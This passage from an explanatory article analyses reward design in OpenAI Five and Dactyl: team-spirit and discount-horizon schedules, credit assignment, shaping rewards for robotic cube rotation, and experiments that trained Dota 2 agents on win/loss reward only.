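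These results support starting with low team spirit, and they are consistent with the variance model in that moderate sharing does little harm. But they cover only the early part of training. A rating of 175 is far below the 254 of the version that beat OG, and Rerun had passed 175 before its team spirit first changed. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that τ = 1.0 would be best late in training because it optimises the team's reward, which is the one they care about, but they did not test this. Even at τ = 1, the heroes were maximising the team's shaped reward, which includes gold and towers as well as winning.

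The small runs suggest that Rerun could have raised team spirit sooner, since it kept the value at 0.3 through the range in which runs at 0.5 learned fastest. Berner and colleagues describe Rerun's schedule as "far from optimized".

Before settling on a gradual increase, the team tried choosing τ at random for each game from four fixed values. The network received the current value as an input, so it could learn to play differently in selfish and selfless games. The researchers hoped this would lead it to explore a wider range of styles. They soon decided it wasn't helping and stopped randomizing τ. The input stayed in the network, however, and 128 leftover parameters later turned out to be slightly harmful.

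### The Divine Rapier

The Divine Rapier, an item in Dota 2, caused a problem in Rerun that had not appeared in the original run. Heroes normally keep their items when they die, but the Divine Rapier falls to the ground, where any hero on either team can pick it up. As Rerun's agents began to use it, their reward per game and TrueSkill rating fell, in what Berner and colleagues describe as a negative feedback loop. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the item banned, the rating kept rising.

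OpenAI Five had used the same item without this problem. The authors hypothesize that the difference came from when the item was introduced. In the original run, they added the Rapier only after raising team spirit to 1, whereas Rerun had every item from the start, when its team spirit was 0.3. At low team spirit, an expensive item that changes hands could make the heroes' rewards more variable and keep the network from learning the reliable value function that PPO needs.

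The sharing formula shows how a higher τ could help. Suppose a Rapier will bring its holder an extra reward of x. If the Rapier passes to a teammate, the first hero's reward falls by (1 − τ)x, which is 0.7x at τ = 0.3 and zero at τ = 1. Team spirit does not prevent this loss when an enemy picks up the Rapier, since the reward then moves to the other team. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing for exchanges within a team.

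Another possible explanation is that the agent's value function was by then good enough to cope with the Rapier. OpenAI added the item on 28 November 2018, about five months into the original run, when the agent had much more experience as well as a higher team spirit. Separating the two explanations would require adding the item late to an agent with a low team spirit, or early to one with τ = 1. Berner and colleagues report neither experiment.

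### Other ways to divide the credit

Team spirit divides reward by a fixed rule, regardless of who caused it, so a hero on the far side of the map receives the same share of the reward for a kill as one that helped with it. Difference rewards, which date from the early 2000s, try to measure each agent's contribution instead. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, each agent receives the team's reward minus the reward the team would have had without that agent.

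Suppose one hero stuns an enemy and another kills it, and neither could have managed the kill alone. The kill is worth 3 to the team. At τ = 0, the killer receives 3 and the helper receives nothing. At τ = 1, all five heroes receive 0.6. With difference rewards, the killer and the helper each receive 3 and the other heroes receive nothing. Difference rewards give much better information about which heroes contributed, but they require working out what would have happened in each hero's absence, which is hard in a game as complicated as Dota 2.

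*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, a method that learns to estimate how much each agent's action contributes to the team's return. During training, a central network that sees all the agents' actions predicts the return from their combined actions. For each agent, COMA then averages the predictions over all the actions available to that agent, weighted by their probabilities, while holding the other agents' actions fixed. The agent's advantage is the prediction for its actual action minus this average. In small StarCraft battles, COMA learned faster than comparable methods and ended up stronger. According to the paper, the central network would probably be harder to train with more agents. Dota 2 has only five heroes to a side, but the average would have to cover thousands of possible actions for each hero.

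Other researchers let the agents decide how much reward to share. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each agent chooses what fraction of its reward to give to each of its neighbours. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) recalculates the fractions at every step. Team spirit is a special case of both schemes in which people choose τ, and every hero keeps 1 − 0.8τ of its reward and gives τ/5 to each teammate.

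Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the closest parallel to OpenAI's rising schedule in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained separate PPO agents to be selfish, then increased reward sharing in steps to find the smallest amount that made the agents cooperate as well as a full team reward did. In one game, seven agents picked apples that grew back more slowly the fewer remained, and the selfish agents stripped the trees bare. In another, an agent had to clean a river before apples would grow.

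In both games, the agents' total reward was highest with partial sharing, equivalent to a team spirit of about 0.82 in the apple game and 0.88 in the river game, and more sharing did not raise it further. With slightly less sharing in the apple game, the average total fell from 540 to 295. In a third game, about collecting mushrooms, sharing reward slightly reduced the total because selfish agents already had good reasons to cooperate.

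Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier, which is also OpenAI's argument for a low τ. However, their agents also learned to cooperate when the amount of sharing was fixed at the right level, starting from agents that had only played alone. The experiments therefore support partial sharing more than a gradual increase in sharing. The games were also designed to put individual and group interests in conflict, whereas in Dota 2 all five heroes win or lose together and the conflict comes from the added rewards.

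Researchers have trained teams of language models with individual credit and with fully shared reward. *COSAC* (2026) uses a counterfactual method to estimate each model's contribution. It tested teams on multiple-choice questions, with rewards that mixed individual accuracy and agreement on the correct answer in three fixed proportions. Its method learned best in all three cases, and its lead was largest when the reward depended entirely on correct agreement.

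*s³* (2026) gives every member of a team the same credit for every action, much like setting τ = 1 from the start. To reduce noise, it compares the results of several independent teams attempting the same problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains all its agents on one collective signal, and notes that PPO with a shared network and only a team reward has matched more elaborate credit-assignment methods on StarCraft benchmarks. OpenAI Five's setup at full team spirit was close to this. Language models also start team training with considerable skill, so they may need less of the clear individual feedback that a low τ gave OpenAI's heroes while they were learning to fight.

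## Lengthening the discount horizon during training

The discount factor determines how much weight future rewards get. OpenAI raised it during training, along with team spirit, which determines whose rewards a hero learns from. When OpenAI Five began training, rewards more than two minutes away had little weight. By the end, a reward ten minutes away kept about half its weight.

### Horizon and half-life

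A discount factor such as 0.9997 is hard to picture as a length of time, so Berner and colleagues convert it into a horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the game time per step, which for OpenAI Five is four frames, or 0.133 seconds.

The formula comes from the return of a hero that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. That return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the hero would collect the same total in 1/(1 − γ) steps, which take H seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count a little.

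If each step lasts T seconds, a reward t seconds away has weight γ^(t/T). When γ is close to 1, ln γ ≈ −(1 − γ), so the weight is about e^(−t/H), where H = T/(1 − γ) is the horizon in seconds. The weight falls to one half at t = H ln 2, so the half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon.

The step length matters as well as γ. If OpenAI Five had acted on every frame, a horizon of 840 seconds would have covered 25,200 steps instead of 6,300. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) reports that repeating each action for several frames with a lower γ consistently beat the usual high γ for the same horizon in game time.

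### The two published schedules

OpenAI published figures for two different training runs. The June 2018 announcement covers the system as it stood on 6 June. In that run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it translated into half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes. The run that Berner and colleagues describe began on 30 June, and its horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds. The two schedules can be compared once they are converted to the same units.

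| Setting | γ | Horizon | Half-life | Steps in horizon | Weight at 5 minutes | Weight at 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2018 run, start | 0.998 | 67 s | 46 s | 500 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| Early June 2018 run, end | 0.9997 | 444 s | 5.1 min | 3,333 | 0.51 | 0.002 |
| OpenAI Five, start | 0.99778 | 60 s | 42 s | 450 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| Rerun, start | 0.99926 | 180 s | 2.1 min | 1,350 | 0.19 | 0.0000003 |
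| Rerun, end | 0.99963 | 360 s | 4.2 min | 2,700 | 0.43 | 0.0006 |
| OpenAI Five, end | 0.99984 | 840 s | 9.7 min | 6,300 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The two 2018 runs started with nearly the same horizon, but the later run's final horizon was almost twice as long as the earlier run's. Rerun's horizon started at 180 seconds and rose to 360 seconds over a day or two, beginning on about day 20, when its TrueSkill rating was 232. OpenAI had planned to increase it further to 840 seconds but stopped the run first. In the original run, the team changed such settings when improvement levelled off, but there are no published dates for the horizon increases.

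These were long horizons for the time. OpenAI noted that the longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. *Reward Tweaking*, published in 2020, found that TD3, another learning algorithm, failed on its test task once the horizon passed about 100 steps, and took this as a sign of a maximum workable discount. Many researchers, including some at OpenAI, had expected long horizons to require new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a task into smaller ones.

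### Which rewards a longer horizon brings in

Suppose a hero can give up 100 gold now for a larger amount in five minutes. Ignoring the game-time factor, the later amount must be about 15,000 gold to justify the sacrifice at a horizon of 60 seconds, so almost no investment of this kind is worthwhile. At a horizon of 840 seconds, it only has to be about 143 gold.

Even at the longest horizon, a win has a weight of only 0.04 at the start of a 45-minute game. Subtracting the enemy's average reward leaves each hero with 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, so the difference is worth 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 at that point. Berner and colleagues give about the same figure for the total reward from one last hit. A choice that raises the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth 0.004, less than the reward for a single unit of gold.

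The shaped rewards therefore determine early play almost entirely. A hero may still learn opening moves that help it win, but mainly because they lead to gold, experience and towers. The effect is weaker in short games. OpenAI Five's second game against OG lasted just under 21 minutes, so at the start of the game the win had a weight of 0.23. In an experiment that rewarded only the result, OpenAI used a horizon of one hour.

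A longer horizon makes a distant win count for more, but it also weakens the incentive to take a win that is already available. In the earlier example of a team that could destroy the ancient at minute 40, waiting a minute reduced the value of the win by 0.63 at γ = 0.9997. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the same wait reduces it by 0.34, so each hero needs about 440 extra gold to make the delay worthwhile, down from 810.

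### Why training starts with a short horizon

The aim in Dota 2 is to win, whether that takes 20 minutes or an hour, so discounting is a training tool, not part of the game. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan et al., 2026) describes setting γ below 1 in such cases as accepting some bias to reduce variance. A short horizon gives the agent a slightly wrong objective that it can estimate more reliably.

A simple model shows how much noise a longer horizon can add. If the reward at each step has independent random variation with variance σ², the variance of the return is

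σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²) ≈ σ²H/(2T).

The variance of the return grows in proportion to the horizon, so going from 60 to 840 seconds multiplies it by 14. An action whose effects all arrive within a few seconds changes the return by about the same amount at either horizon, so judging it from raw returns would take about 14 times as much experience at the longer horizon.

PPO avoids much of this noise by relying on the value network. OpenAI's settings gave each one-step difference about 5% less weight than the one before, so the weight falls to 36% after 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds. Rewards from further ahead affect the advantage mostly through the network's predictions, which are poor early in training. If the target for every one-step update of V were too high by ε, V would end up too high by ε/(1 − γ), which is 450ε at a horizon of 60 seconds and 6,300ε at 840 seconds.

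Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a related result for an agent that estimates its environment's transition probabilities from data and then plans with those estimates. Write h for the planning horizon in steps, 1/(1 − γ), and h* for the horizon used to judge the result. With probability at least 1 − p, the value lost by planning with the shorter horizon and imperfect estimates is at most

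R_max(h* − h) + 2R_max h² √(log(2|S||A||Π|/p) / 2n).

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which shrinks as h grows. The second is the loss from inaccurate estimates, which grows with h but shrinks with more data. The best horizon under this bound is therefore usually neither the shortest nor the longest, and it lengthens as data accumulates.

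The remaining quantity, |Π|, counts the policies that could be best for some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, since the agent simply takes the largest immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, the count rises to at least |A|^(|S|−2). With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A short horizon therefore acts like regularization elsewhere in machine learning, where restricting the choice of models makes it harder to fit noise. In experiments on 1,000 random environments of that size, Jiang and colleagues found that the best γ could be lower than the one used to evaluate the policy, and that it tended to rise with more data.

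OpenAI Five did not plan with an estimated model, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) gives a closer result: in several methods that learn values from one-step differences, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit regularization term. How much this regularization helps depends on the data. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found support for shorter horizons, especially when the agent cannot see the full state, as in Dota 2.

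A short horizon encourages short-sighted play. At one stage, OpenAI's agents developed a habit of moving as a group of five along a single lane and fighting whoever they met. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local optimum with a higher short-term reward but a lower long-term one, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes. They responded by penalizing agents for being in the wrong lane. They do not say what the horizon was at the time, or whether a longer one would have broken the habit.

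### Tests of rising discounts on other tasks

Researchers had tried raising the discount factor γ during training before OpenAI Five. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Atari games and reduced 1 − γ by 2% every 250,000 steps until γ reached 0.99. In four of five games, average scores after 20 million steps were higher than with γ fixed at 0.99. In Q*bert the average was 13,031, compared with 7,960 for fixed γ.

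The Seaquest results also show the danger of starting with a short horizon. The average score rose from 4,072 to 6,095, but only because two of the five runs scored above 11,000. The other three scored about 2,600, worse than any run with the fixed discount. François-Lavet and colleagues attribute such failures to local optima, since a low γ reduces exploration. Raising γ beyond 0.99 made the network badly overestimate values, and scores collapsed.

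*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) raised γ from 0.97 to 0.997 during training, which lengthened the horizon from 33 steps to 333. The agent was limited to about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. In the paper's ablation, this schedule beat a fixed γ.

A test from October 2026 was less favourable. *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) included, as one of the baselines for its own method, an agent whose γ rose steadily from 0.80 to 0.99. This agent did slightly better than a similar agent with a fixed γ at balancing a pole, and about equally well at driving a car out of a valley. It did worse in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm and loses 1 point per step until it succeeds. Its total score there was −66,684, compared with −37,900 for the fixed-γ agent.

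The low starting discount may explain that failure. At γ = 0.80 the horizon is five steps, while even well-trained agents needed more than 100 steps to swing the arm up. OpenAI Five's initial horizon of 450 steps (60 seconds) was also far shorter than a game, but its agents received rewards within seconds for gold, experience and damage to towers. Without those rewards, they would have had almost nothing to learn from until the last few minutes of each game, so the short initial horizon depended on the hand-written reward. Dactyl, where feedback on success or failure came within seconds, kept a fixed discount.

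### Resuming a skilled agent at longer horizons

To test longer horizons, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained at 180 seconds and resumed its training at several horizons, including 180 seconds as a baseline. They then measured how often each version beat the original agent. Win rates rose with the horizon up to the longest values tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although each further increase helped less.

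*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the training could assign credit accurately over several minutes. But changing the horizon also changed the objective. A win ten minutes away has a weight of 0.04 at a horizon of 180 seconds and 0.43 at 12 minutes. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving more weight to winning, which is what the test measured, rather than from better long-term planning. Either way, the value network had to make useful predictions several minutes ahead.

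The agents' behaviour is weaker evidence of long-term planning. In June 2018, OpenAI observed that its heroes gave up gold to group together and attack towers, and took this as a sign that the system was optimising over a long horizon. But the published reward function rewards every hero for damage to a tower, even before the tower falls. If the June system had similar weights, the reward would have favoured the same behaviour even in a fairly short-sighted agent.

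Rerun surpassed the final OpenAI Five with a horizon of 360 seconds, compared with its opponent's 840. In an appendix, Berner and colleagues cite this as evidence that the increase from 360 to 840 seconds was "ultimately not important". Elsewhere they write that Rerun would probably have kept improving, partly because its horizon had not reached the final setting. Both statements can be true if the last increase brings a small gain that an agent can do without, as the diminishing returns in the resumed runs suggest.

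None of these experiments tests whether training had to start with a short horizon. Testing that would require training new agents from scratch on the full shaped reward, some with a long horizon throughout and others with a rising one. Rerun started at 180 seconds, which shows only that the original 60 seconds was shorter than necessary.

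## Dactyl's reward for turning a cube in the hand

Dactyl's reward had three terms, compared with OpenAI Five's 21 events. At every step, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the agent

r_t = d_t − d_{t+1},

where d_t is the angle in radians between the block's orientation and the target orientation before the movement, and d_{t+1} is the angle after it. The agent received an additional 5 when the angle fell below 0.4 radians, which counted as reaching the target, and −20 when it dropped the block.

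Any two orientations of a solid object differ by one rotation about some axis, and d is the angle of that rotation, between 0 and π (180 degrees). The simulator tracks the block's exact orientation, so computing d requires no sensors or human judgement. Dactyl needed the reward only during training, so the physical hand never had to calculate it.

Each training episode began with the block on the palm in a random orientation. The hand made 100 random movements, and the program discarded the attempt if the block fell off. The agent then worked through one target after another until it dropped the block, succeeded 50 times or reached an 8-second timeout. The timeout carried no penalty, but the agent lost the chance to earn more reward.

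### One 90-degree goal

Suppose the target is a quarter turn away, so d starts at π/2, or about 1.57. The progress rewards add up to the starting angle minus the final angle, regardless of how many steps the hand takes or what route the block follows. The amounts below are undiscounted.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Turning the block from 90 degrees to 0.4 radians from the target | 1.57 − 0.40 = 1.17 |
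| Reaching the target | 5 |
| The whole goal | 6.17 |
| Turning the block 30 degrees away from the target and back | −0.52 + 0.52 = 0 |
| Dropping the block | −20 |

Dropping the block cancels the reward from about three goals that each require a quarter turn. The distance to the target changes this number little. Reaching a target 180 degrees away earns 7.74 and reaching one just beyond 0.4 radians earns about 5, so a drop always cancels the reward from between 2.6 and 4 goals.

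An agent that never moves the block earns nothing and loses nothing until its time runs out. If a quarter turn can end only in success or a drop, it is worth attempting only when the chance of a drop is below 6.17/26.17, or about 24%. This calculation ignores later goals, but it shows how a clumsy agent could learn to do nothing. The progress term counteracts this because small, safe turns towards the target earn reward immediately, even if the block never reaches it.

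A skilled agent loses more reward from the episode ending than from the penalty. If it reaches a quarter-turn goal every four seconds, its future goals have a discounted value of about 59, nearly three times the penalty of 20. The penalty therefore matters most early in training, when the agent would reach few further goals anyway.

The progress term also means the agent doesn't have to find the target by accident. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the block task in which every target had one face of the block pointing straight up. A block that settled flat at random would have the right face up one time in six. It would also be within 0.4 radians of the right heading about 13% of the time, so it would match the target about 2% of the time. Hindsight experience replay, covered in the next section, addresses the same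 problem without a progress term.

### How close the reward comes to potential-based shaping

Unlike the bicycle agent, Dactyl's agent loses exactly as much for turning the block away as it gains for turning it back. This makes the progress term nearly potential-based, with the potential Φ = −d. The proper shaping term would be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = d_t − γd_{t+1},

and Dactyl's term is

d_t − d_{t+1} = F − (1 − γ)d_{t+1}.

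The difference is a small penalty at every step, proportional to the remaining angle. With γ = 0.998, the penalty for a block a quarter turn from its target is about 0.003 per step, or 0.04 per second. If the block stayed there for the full 8 seconds, the penalty would total about 0.3, compared with the bonus of 5 for reaching the target. The penalty gives the agent a slight incentive to finish sooner, as does the discount on the bonus.

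Because of discounting, a turn and its reversal also do not cancel exactly. If the hand turns the block 30 degrees towards the target and undoes the turn a second later, the agent gains about 0.013. It would have gained 0.52 by leaving the block turned, so it has no incentive to rock the block back and forth.

A larger departure from potential-based shaping occurs when a new target appears. The angle jumps from just under 0.4 to, say, 1.57, although the block has not moved. A true shaping term would penalize the agent for this jump, because the potential falls from −0.4 to −1.57. The agent would regain the lost reward on the way to the new target, and over a long series of goals the shaping rewards would almost cancel. Dactyl's formula instead compares the angles to the same target before and after one movement, so the jump brings no penalty. Over 50 quarter-turn goals, the agent accumulates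 about 59 in progress rewards and 250 in bonuses.

The shaping theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that Dactyl's reward preserves the best policy. But this gap is much harder to exploit than the corresponding one in Dota 2, where a team can keep collecting gold while delaying a win. Dactyl's agent has to reach the current target and get a new one before it can earn the progress reward again. The uncancelled reward acts like a slightly larger bonus for each goal.

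### A fixed 40-second horizon

With γ = 0.998 and 80-millisecond steps, Dactyl's horizon was 0.08/0.002 = 40 seconds throughout training, with a half-life of about 28 seconds.

A bonus at the 8-second limit keeps 82% of its weight, so even an untrained agent received a strong signal from each goal. At four seconds per goal, the horizon covers ten goals. The agent therefore benefits from finishing each goal with the block in a secure position, since a drop soon afterwards would still count heavily against it.

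### What the hand learned without a reward for it

The reward has no term for the fingers, but the trained policy used several techniques that roboticists had described in human and robot hands. In finger gaiting, some fingers hold the object while others let go and take a new grip. In finger pivoting, two fingers hold the block and it rotates about the line between them. The policy also coordinated several fingers at once and used gravity to help turn the block.

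For precise grips, the policy usually used the little finger rather than the index or middle finger. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot's little finger has an extra joint, which makes it more dexterous. A reward for imitating human grips might have discouraged this adaptation.

The OpenAI researchers write that they used no human demonstrations and "do not encode any prior into the reward function". This is accurate about technique, since no term favours a particular grip or sequence of contacts, but the progress term does assume that a smaller angle means the block is closer to success. This does little harm when a manoeuvre has to turn the block away from the goal for a moment, because the agent recovers the lost reward when it turns the block back.

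The freedom to choose a technique also led to problems on the physical robot. The most common failure was dropping the block while tilting the wrist down, and the joint that tilts the wrist broke more often than any other. The team locked this joint rather than adding a penalty for moving it, and continued training an existing policy because learning from scratch with a locked wrist had proved difficult. The new policy handled the block more deliberately and reached a median of 28.5 targets in a row on the robot, compared with 13 for the original, although the two sets of trials were run at different times.

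Abrupt commands can damage a robot, so the team also used a filter, rather than a reward term, to reduce jerky movements. The filter blended each new command with earlier ones before it reached the joints, both in simulation and on the real hand. Dactyl's reward could be short partly because other parts of the system handled problems that a designer might have addressed in the reward.

### Where the engineering went

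Most of the effort described in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* went into making a policy trained in simulation work on a real hand. The simulator modeled the hand's rubber fingertips as rigid and applied force directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the real hand's joints.

The team first calibrated the simulator. They recorded a few minutes of movement on the robot, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted the model until its joint angles matched the recording. This set 264 parameter values, including the friction, stiffness and range of each joint and the strength of each motor.

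They then varied the simulation around these values, a technique called domain randomization. In each episode the block could be up to 5% larger or smaller, and the masses of objects and parts of the hand could range from 50% to 150% of normal. Friction varied by up to 30%. The program also added sensor noise, delayed some commands, imitated slack in the tendons and occasionally pushed the block with a random force. A policy that could handle all these variations was more likely to work on the real hand.

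Without randomization, the agent learned to rotate the block after about 3 years of simulated experience, which took roughly 1.5 hours. Reaching the same performance with full randomization took about 100 years of experience and 50 hours. The reward was enough to teach the basic task quickly, and nearly all the additional training made the policy robust to different physical conditions.

Tests on the robot showed the value of that training. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies with different parts of the randomization removed and gave each one ten trials. A trial ended after a drop, 50 successes or 80 seconds without a success.

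| Simulation used for training | Median targets in a row | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 50 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 45 |
| No physical variation | 2 | 7 |
| No delays, slack or other unmodelled effects | 2 | 16 |
| No randomizations | 0 | 6 |

Only the simulation differed between these policies, so the reward cannot explain why one managed 13 rotations and another usually managed none. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, and the best policy's results ranged from 1 to 50 rotations. Still, the gap between 13 and 0 is large, and the team alternated trials of the policies in case the robot's condition changed.

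In simulation the fully randomized policy had a median of 50, the maximum possible, so a better reward could have added little to its simulated score. The main room for improvement was in the transfer to the robot. The median on the robot fell to 3.5 when the team replaced the control network with one that had no memory. A network with memory could use the first few seconds of a trial to adapt to the particular hand and block.

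Some obstacles were unrelated to learning, such as a timing bug that OpenAI describes in its post on Dactyl. One engineer kept getting much better results than the others from the same policy because his faster laptop hid the bug. When the team fixed it, everyone's results improved.

### Reusing the reward for a Rubik's cube

For the Rubik's cube project, Akkaya and colleagues kept Dactyl's rewards and discount factor. The agent's reward was again the reduction in distance to the goal, plus 5 for reaching the goal and minus 20 for dropping the cube. The distance now covered the whole system's state, including the angles of the cube's faces and its orientation in the hand.

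A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the sequence of moves. The neural network carried them out by flipping the cube to bring a different face to the top or by giving the top face a quarter turn. The hand could turn the top face much more easily than the others, so it turned only that face, flipping the cube first when necessary. Training used randomly chosen flips and turns, so the network never had to learn how to solve the puzzle.

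This division of work kept the reward simple. Distance to the goal measures progress well when the goal is one flip or one quarter turn away, but not over the whole puzzle, because solving a scrambled cube often requires disturbing pieces that are already in place. A reward for solving the entire cube would have needed a different measure of progress. Without one, the agent would have had to discover long sequences of moves with little feedback.

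The success rates come from ten trials with one fixed scramble, which required 26 face turns and 17 flips. The best policy completed all 43 moves in two trials and at least 22 moves in six. It used a modified cube with built-in sensors that measured the face angles. When the system had to estimate those angles from camera images, it completed at least 22 moves in two trials and never completed all 43.

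Akkaya and colleagues also tested the new methods on the original block task, which shows how much could change while the reward stayed the same. They first reran the 2018 policy. The hand and the simulation had both changed since 2018, and the policy's median fell from 13 to 2. A newly trained policy with the 2018 randomizations had a median of 1 on the robot, despite scoring 50 in simulation. The team had spent months tuning the original randomizations by hand and had not repeated that work for the new hardware.

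OpenAI's solution was automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulated environment, and the program widens the range of each physical parameter whenever the policy performs well enough near the current limit. The best policy trained this way had a median of 42 on the block task. It also had a larger network and months of training, so randomization may not account for the whole improvement. The reward terms were the same as in 2018.

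The same reward terms produced different styles of movement in the two tasks. The block policy tossed the block around to turn it over, while the Rubik's cube policy flipped the cube much more carefully. Akkaya and colleagues explain that this avoided accidentally misaligning the faces. A misaligned face increased the distance to the goal, so the reward discouraged rough handling without a separate penalty.

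According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the team had solved the cube in simulation by July 2017. A year later, the physical hand could still only manipulate a block.

### Later rewards for similar tasks

Researchers working on other hands have often added more terms. *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation* (Chen, Xu and Agrawal, 2021) describes training a simulated hand to turn more than 2,000 differently shaped objects, with a penalty on large actions to make the movements smoother. With the hand facing upwards, the policy learned on its own to throw the object into the air with a spin and catch it when it reached the right orientation. This worked for objects of many shapes, even though the policy had no information about their shapes. On a real robot, a designer might want to discourage throwing, which would take another reward term or a change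 to the hand's controls.

*PTLD* (Chen, Mukadam and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer reward to train a four-fingered hand with touch sensors. Its reward for turning an object to a target has 17 terms, which the table below groups by function.

| Terms | What they are for |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the target; bonus for reaching it | Completing the current goal |
| Streak of successes | Continuing to the next goal |
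| Fingertip contact; object's position | Keeping the object stable and centred |
| Distance from the fingertips to the object | Keeping the fingers close enough to act on it |
| Distance from the starting finger pose | Preventing the fingers from curling into positions they cannot recover from |
| Speed of the object; joint acceleration; size and change of actions; joint limits | Smooth movement within the hand's range |
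| Torque and mechanical work | Limiting effort |
| Running out of time; time elapsed | Discouraging delay |

The finger-pose penalty also encourages finger gaiting, in which the fingers step around the object by releasing it and returning for a new grip. Dactyl learned finger gaiting without such a term, but its block could rest on an upturned palm. In the later task, the fingers had to hold the object up, so a finger curling out of position was a more serious problem. The extra terms therefore do not show that Dactyl's designers left something out.

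Unlike Dactyl's reward, the one in *PTLD* includes a term that rewards the agent at every step for how close the object is to the target. The term is roughly one divided by the remaining angle. Leaving aside a small constant in the formula, the agent earns about five times as much per step from this term when the object is 0.3 radians from the target as when it is a quarter turn away. On its own, the term would encourage the agent to hover just short of the target, since reaching it brings a new and usually more distant one. The bonuses for success and streaks and the penalties for delay counteract this. Dactyl's agent had no such incentive, because it earned nothing for holding the block still.

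Chen, Mukadam and colleagues compare sensors and training methods while keeping the reward fixed, so their results do not show how many of its 17 terms the policy needed. The physical hand averaged 3.3 goals per trial with touch sensing and 2.1 without it.

Some recent work still uses short rewards. In *Aero Hand Open*, Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained an inexpensive tendon-driven hand to keep a cube rotating about a vertical axis. The task had no target orientation, and the reward had three active terms: the speed of rotation, a penalty for dropping the cube, and a penalty for changing the action between steps. The last term kept the commands within the motors' speed and smooth enough to work on the real hand. The software also offered terms for the cube's linear velocity and the hand's pose, torque and energy, but the researchers set these to zero.

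The rotation term resembles Dactyl's progress term. Speed multiplied by time is the angle turned, so the rewards add up to the net rotation, and rocking the cube back and forth adds nothing to the total. Each radian adds 1 and a drop subtracts 5, which cancels the reward from about four-fifths of a full turn.

The drop penalty matters more here than it did for a skilled Dactyl policy. With a discount factor of 0.97 and 20 steps a second, the horizon is 1.7 seconds. At the policy's simulated speed of about half a radian per second, the rotation an agent gives up by ending the episode is worth less than 1, so without the explicit penalty it would have little reason to avoid a drop. The policy worked on the physical hand without further training. It turned the cube about once every 55 seconds and did not drop it during a 16-second recording.

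## What happened when the extra rewards were removed

In two tests, OpenAI trained Dota 2 agents without the added rewards, such as those for gold and towers, leaving only the reward for winning or losing. Both agents became competent, but they learned much more slowly than agents trained with the full reward function, and neither matched OpenAI's best.

### Two agents that learned only from results

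The first test used the one-against-one version of the game, where the usual reward covered last hits, kills and similar events. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly. Its progress also levelled off somewhat in the middle of training, whereas OpenAI's learning curves were usually smooth. The agent still reached the standard of semi-professional players, with a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one bot.

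The win/loss agent trained on 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, while the same announcement lists 60,000 cores and 256 GPUs for OpenAI's one-against-one bot. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from having less than a tenth of the hardware rather than from the reward. The hardware may also explain part of the tenfold slowdown if that was measured in days rather than in games played.

In the second test, Berner and colleagues trained an agent without the shaped reward in a small run of the five-against-five game. It reached a rating of 155, about 50 points above the scripted bot, so it would have beaten the bot almost every time. The version that beat OG was rated about 100 points higher than this agent. Berner and colleagues call the agent's result surprising. They also report "a large penalty to sample efficiency", meaning that the agent needed much more experience than one trained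 with the shaped reward, but they give no ratio to compare with the tenfold slowdown in the first test.

| | One against one | Five against five |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with win/loss reward only | 70 | 155 |
| Reference points on the same scale | 90 for OpenAI's best bot | About 100 for the scripted bot, 254 for the version that beat OG |
| Cost in training | About ten times slower | Large, with no figure given |

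The ratings in the two columns are on different scales, so the second agent's 155 does not mean it was the better player. A rating of 70 meant semi-professional play in the one-against-one game, but a bot rated about 100 in the full game could beat only beginners.

The second test also changed more than the reward. OpenAI gave the win/loss agent a horizon of one hour, compared with 180 seconds for the baseline. The shorter horizon would have been impractical because it gives almost no weight to a win 45 minutes away, whereas a one-hour horizon gives that win a weight of 0.47. But a longer horizon can slow learning by itself, and OpenAI did not report a run with the one-hour horizon and the shaped reward, which would have separated the effect of the horizon from that of the reward.

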